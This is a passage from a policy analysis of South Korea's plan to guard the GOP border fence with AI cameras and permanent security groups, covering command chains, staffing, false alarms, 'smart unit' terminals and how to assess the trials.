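The 22nd and 5th Divisions both have some form of AI surveillance. The 22nd has had its new cameras since the end of 2024, and the 5th had an "AI guard operations centre" by August 2026. With 2027 funding for the rest of the line in doubt, the Army may have had few other divisions to choose from.

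The 22nd Division has also been a candidate for reorganisation for years. After the swimmer's crossing in 2021, the ministry's Defense Reform Office led a review of the division with experts from the Joint Chiefs and Army headquarters, according to Yang's *Can the Military Remodel the 22nd Division?* The ministry was also considering bringing in civilian experts. Some feared that disbanding the 23rd Division would leave the 22nd with even more to guard. A unit that only watches the fence would be a natural solution.

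The 5th has no coast, so it is more like the other divisions on the line. If a security group works there, that will be better evidence for the rest of the front than a success at the 22nd would be. But neither division can test how a security group would cope with old cameras and frequent false alarms, which most other divisions may still have if the new equipment comes late.

The choice also limits what the Army can learn about brigades. A brigade is supposed to run the fence for several divisions of one corps, but the 5th Division belongs to the 5th Corps and the 22nd to the 3rd Corps. With only one group in each of the two corps, the Army will not have tested this arrangement before the second stage. It could test it by setting up a second group in one of the two corps before it decides.

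### An alarm at two in the morning

At present, when a fence sensor goes off and the camera image is unclear, the battalion's control room judges the alert while a quick-reaction team goes to the spot. If the team finds signs of a person, the battalion commander reports to the brigade, the brigade to the division, and the division to the corps. Everyone up to the brigade commander belongs to whichever brigade is on rotation at the fence.

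The Army has published only the level at which each new unit would stand. The rest of the comparison below is inference from that.

| | Brigades taking turns | GOP security group | GOP security brigade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who watches | Soldiers of the brigade on duty | The division's permanent guards | The corps's permanent guards |
| Who judges the alarm | Battalion control room | Probably the same | The same, or one control room for a longer stretch |
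| Who moves first | Quick-reaction team | Quick-reaction team | Quick-reaction team |
| The report goes up through | Brigade, division, corps | Group, division, corps | Brigade, corps |
| Lowest commander over both the guards and the combat units behind them | Division commander | Division commander | Corps commander |

In the first stage, the chain of command barely changes. The group commander replaces the brigade commander, and the number of headquarters stays the same. The change is greater for the control room staff, who no longer leave when their brigade's turn ends.

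The second stage removes the division from the chain, at least in peacetime, so reports pass through one fewer headquarters. But it complicates the response, as the last row shows. *병역자원 33만→12만…드론·로봇·AI로 바뀌는 전장* (송, 2026) describes Ahn's plan as having AI detect something unusual and mobile troops respond. If those troops come from a division in the FEBA while the guards belong to the corps, the guard brigade's commander can't order them to the fence. He has to ask the corps to order the division to send them, and an intruder may already have crossed by then.

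The Army could avoid this problem by giving each guard brigade its own response companies, which would require more soldiers. Alternatively, the corps could order in advance that a named company in each division obey the guard brigade whenever an alarm sounds. This would require no extra soldiers, but that company couldn't be away on exercise.

It is doubtful that either new chain would have helped much in the 2021 and 2022 crossings. Both times the alarm got no further than the control room, so it never reached the levels the Army now wants to rearrange. A shorter chain might have saved some of the 31 minutes the unit later took to report the swimmer, but by then he had been ashore for more than three hours.

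A corps-level unit would help more where two divisions meet. Someone who climbs the fence near the boundary can walk from one division's area into the next within minutes, and today the first division's control room has to hand over tracking to the second's. A guard brigade would watch both sides of the boundary. The same problem would remain at the boundaries between corps, but there are fewer of those.

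### One rule for loaded guns

The Army might also want a single guard commander in each corps so that all the outposts follow the same rules. A ministry inspection found many cases in which guards at GPs and GOPs had not loaded their weapons, including machine guns and other crew-operated weapons. 서울신문's *1군단 이어 2·3군단 '빈총 경계'* (2026) reports that the practice first came to light in the 1st Corps and that inspectors then found it in the 2nd and 3rd. Some units had changed the instructions without written authority, and they did a poor job of reporting the practice to their superiors and correcting it.

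A guard brigade's commander would have one set of instructions to check instead of several divisions' versions. As a specialist in this one job, he would also have less excuse for not knowing whether his sentries' guns were loaded. But the ministry also gave warnings to the corps and to the Ground Operations Command above them. Moving responsibility for the fence from the divisions to the corps therefore puts it under headquarters that had failed to notice or stop the same practice.

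### What the combat brigades gain

How much training time the combat units in the FEBA gain depends on where the guards come from.

A division that always keeps one of its three brigades guarding the border fence has two free to train. If the Army brings in guards from elsewhere, all three are free, and the division has 50 percent more combat troops available behind the line.

With troop numbers falling, though, the Army will more likely turn one of the three brigades into the security group. That leaves two brigades free at any time, the same number as before, so the division gains no extra combat troops on a given day. The benefit is that the same two brigades can train without a break. They can plan a full year of exercises and don't have to relearn how to fight as a brigade after each border rotation.

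The division gains soldiers only if the group is smaller than the brigade it replaces, which the cameras are meant to make possible. On the 22nd Division's land border, going from about 2,640 soldiers to the 720 implied by the 2040 target would free at most 1,920 for the forward edge of the battle area (FEBA). The Army may well not let the division keep them, since the whole force is to shrink by 2040.

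The 22nd Division has a further difficulty because it also guards 70 km of coast, which a group for the GOP line would not cover. If the Coast Guard doesn't take over that coast, part of the division will still be guarding it while the 5th Division's combat brigades train.

### What they lose

If a brigade never goes up to the fence, its soldiers will soon lose their knowledge of the ground in front of it. Conscripts serve 18 months, so by about April 2029 no conscript in the 5th Division's combat brigades will have stood guard on the GOP line with his unit. Officers and sergeants will keep their knowledge of the ground longer, until they move to other posts.

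In an invasion, these brigades might have to go forward at night to help the guards or cover their retreat. They would then need someone who knew which tracks wash out in the rain and where the minefields begin. The Army could keep some of this knowledge by sending platoon leaders and sergeants to the fence for a few weeks each year, or by holding exercises just behind it. Either would probably use only a little of the training time the Army had gained.

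The Army also hasn't explained what the guards would do in a war. They could hold their posts, fall back through the combat units, or stay behind as scouts. The brigade now guarding the fence has mortars and the training to fight as a brigade, while a small group of camera operators and quick-reaction teams would have less of both.

### Guards who never rotate

Guards who stay for years should know their cameras and their stretch of fence better than soldiers in rotation do. But the members of a security group would work night shifts on a remote ridge for as long as they belong to it, without the scheduled relief that a rotating brigade gets, and nearly all of the alarms they answer would be false. If a guard handles 17 false alarms in a shift and works 250 shifts a year, he will have answered 17,000 of them by the end of a four-year term. Few people would respond to the last one as quickly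 as the first, and it isn't clear whether the guards' experience would make up for their boredom.

The group can rotate its own people to limit this. Suppose it keeps a quarter of its soldiers away from the fence at any time, for rest and training. To have 720 on a 30 km stretch, it then needs

720 ÷ 0.75 = 960.

The extra 240 would reduce the saving, but without them the Army would have a small force with no spare capacity on the duty where inattention has already harmed it most.

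Recruiting may be even harder. The armed forces are already short of junior sergeants, and postings in a security group are far from cities, schools and jobs for spouses. In his speech of 1 October 2026, President Lee said that the government would sharply raise basic pay for junior officers and sergeants from 2027, along with incentives for sergeants who sign up for a short term, NewsTomato reported. Because he was speaking of the forces as a whole, the increases would make the Army more attractive but give nobody a reason to prefer Goseong to a base near Seoul. The Army would need to add a hardship allowance or promise a better posting afterwards.

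The group would also compete with every other modernising unit for technicians. 송 points out that an army with more machines needs people to operate and repair them, analyse the data, and protect the networks against jamming and hacking.

The ministry also plans a pilot in 2027 in which civilian contractors handle non-combat upkeep at GOPs so that soldiers can concentrate on guarding, according to 이데일리's *軍, 내년부터 GOP 비전투 업무 민간위탁* (2026). It is unclear which jobs or outposts the pilot covers, though cooking and building repairs seem likely. The change could improve living conditions at the outposts as well as free soldiers, if contractors are willing to travel there in winter. The Army would need a plan for when contractors can't get there, since outposts still need food in a crisis.

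### "Smart" units by 2034

At the same audit, the Army announced that it would turn all its units into AI-based "smart units" by 2034. This plan is separate from the security groups, though the two overlap at the GOP line, and it mostly concerns units' internal operations.

The centrepiece is a smartphone-shaped terminal called the "Korean Tactical Edition". *육군, 2034년까지 전 부대 'AI 스마트부대' 전환* (오, 2026) and 이 both report that soldiers would use it for tasks ranging from personnel and supply paperwork to flying drones and processing targets. The terminal would show the tactical situation in real time. The Army also wants to connect it to a platform for remotely managing buildings and equipment at isolated posts, and to develop AI agents that look for signs of trouble in a unit and help prevent accidents.

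The most useful part of this plan for a general outpost (GOP) may be the routine software that checks every clock, camera and battery on the line each hour. It would easily have caught the server clock that was wrong in January 2022, and it doesn't need very advanced AI. Drone control is less immediately useful because flights beyond the fence need UN Command's consent.

Putting so much on one device is risky because someone who steals an unlocked terminal, or hacks the network behind it, might see patrol positions and the duty roster. The Army could limit what each soldier's terminal can do, so that a guard's device has no access to targeting, but it is unclear whether it plans to.

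The 9th Infantry Division in Goyang, northwest of Seoul, is a test unit for the scheme. On 28 October the Army showed reporters a generative AI system there called Arvis, which it developed itself in August 2025 and put into service in 2026. *Can't answer it all, but South Korean Army AI cuts paperwork* (Hwang, 2026) describes a demonstration in which someone asked Arvis where Kim Jong-un was, and it replied that it had no access to that information. The Army also used a mannequin to show an AI system that runs on a phone-like device strapped to a soldier's chest. A system that helps with paperwork could save a short-handed outpost some hours, but it is not evidence about cameras on the fence.

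### The dates in the press

The Army wants to build trial "smart" systems at one corps-level unit, one GOP and one GP. 이 writes that the Army will do so "next year" and then expand the scheme step by step "from 2027". The article appeared in October 2026, so both phrases refer to 2027, and the three trial sites are most likely the first step of the expansion.

The sentence may also come from a plan written in 2025, when "next year" would have meant 2026. But the article's headline also places the GP and GOP systems in the coming year, which favours 2027. If 2027 is right, the Army has left no time between trying the system at the border and extending it to other units.

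이 also reports that the Army finished its tests at the 9th Division and elsewhere by 2024, although Hwang calls the division a test unit in October 2026. The Army probably finished a first round of tests and kept using the division to test new equipment. Arvis can't have been part of the tests that ended in 2024.

Several other border projects start in 2027 as well, and it is easy to mix them up:

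| Project | First step | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|
| GOP security groups | 1 October 2027, two divisions | Not published |
| GOP security brigades | After the assessment | Not published |
| "Smart" units | 2027, including one GOP and one GP | 2034 |
| Contractors at GOPs | Pilot in 2027 | Not published |
| Moving the Civilian Control Line | 2027 | Not published |
| Cutting GOP troops to about 6,000 | In phases | About 2040 |

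The trial GP is probably not the one that the military is rebuilding under the 5th Corps. That project costs 14.4 billion won and is due for completion in 2029, two years after the trial, but it shows what a nearly unstaffed GP might look like. Asia Economy reported in March 2026 that no soldiers would live there in peacetime. A tower would carry cameras, lidar and radar that can penetrate foliage, and reconnaissance drones would take off from a bunker with an opening roof. The GP would also have a machine gun and a grenade launcher that soldiers fire by remote control.

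This links sensors to weapons more closely than anything the Army has announced for the GOP line. The weapons still need an operator, as the name "remote controlled weapon system" implies. But if a security group or brigade later ran such a post as well as the fence behind it, operators in the same control room might both receive the alerts and fire the weapons. The Army has not said whether the new units would be involved with GPs.

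### After the audit

There is no sign in the Korean press up to early December that Ahn's successor, Kang Shin-chul, has changed the plan, and his view of it is unclear.

When Kang appeared before the committee on 26 October, the last day of the audit, the parties argued mainly over when South Korea should take back wartime command of its forces from the US-led combined command. The fence came up because a woman in her thirties had crossed the Civilian Control Line from the south and reached the GOP fence. *與 '전작권 조속 환수' 野 '안보 공백 우려'* (2026), in the business daily 이투데이, reports that Sung Il-jong of the People Power Party questioned Kang about her.

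Her case raises the question of how the new units will divide responsibility. The fence sensors are meant to catch people coming from the north, and the checkpoints several kilometres behind them are meant to stop people coming from the south. If the security group takes the fence and the combat brigades keep the checkpoints, responsibility for a stranger walking north will pass from one unit to the other. Once the Civilian Control Line moves closer to the fence, they will have less time to find such a person.

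### What the Army has not published

Most of the figures that would allow an outsider to judge the plan are missing.

- **The size of the units.** The 22nd Division's group could be anything from a large battalion to a brigade. The mix of conscripts and sergeants is also unknown.
- **The number of brigades and their date.** Four corps hold the line: the 1st, 5th, 2nd and 3rd, from west to east. One brigade for each would make four, with about 62 km of line apiece. If they shared the 6,000 soldiers planned for 2040 equally, each would have 1,500.
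- **The cost.** The new groups will need barracks, vehicles and probably higher pay, on top of cameras. None of this has a published price.
- **The performance the AI must reach.** The Army has given no maximum number of false alarms and no minimum share of intruders that the system must detect.
- **The criteria of the assessment.** It is unclear what the Army will measure, for how long, and whether anyone outside the Army will check the result.

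송 reports that the cut to 6,000 depends on a review at each stage of whether the arrangement works in operation. This goes some way towards meeting the critics' demand for proof before soldiers leave. But the review is a safeguard only if the arrangement can fail it, and without published criteria it is impossible to tell whether it can.

Counting intrusions would be a poor criterion. The 22nd Division had four publicly known failures at its fence and shore between October 2012 and October 2026. If such failures happened at random at that rate, the chance of a year without any would be

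e^(−4/14) ≈ 0.75.

The new group would thus have a 75% chance of a clean first year even if it were no better than the brigades it replaced. The Army would learn far more by staging unannounced crossings at both the new group and a neighbouring division that still rotates its brigades. That comparison could still mislead, because the contractors, the new terminals and the Civilian Control Line may all change at the same outposts in the same year.

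A group that starts on 1 October won't work in thick foliage and monsoon rain until the summer of 2028, so a fair assessment is unlikely to be finished before that autumn.

The Army has time to test the first groups for two full years, which would still leave five years before the number of 20-year-old men begins to fall steeply. According to 송, the ministry expects that number to fall from 257,000 in 2022 to 228,000 by 2035, and then to about 120,000 by 2043.
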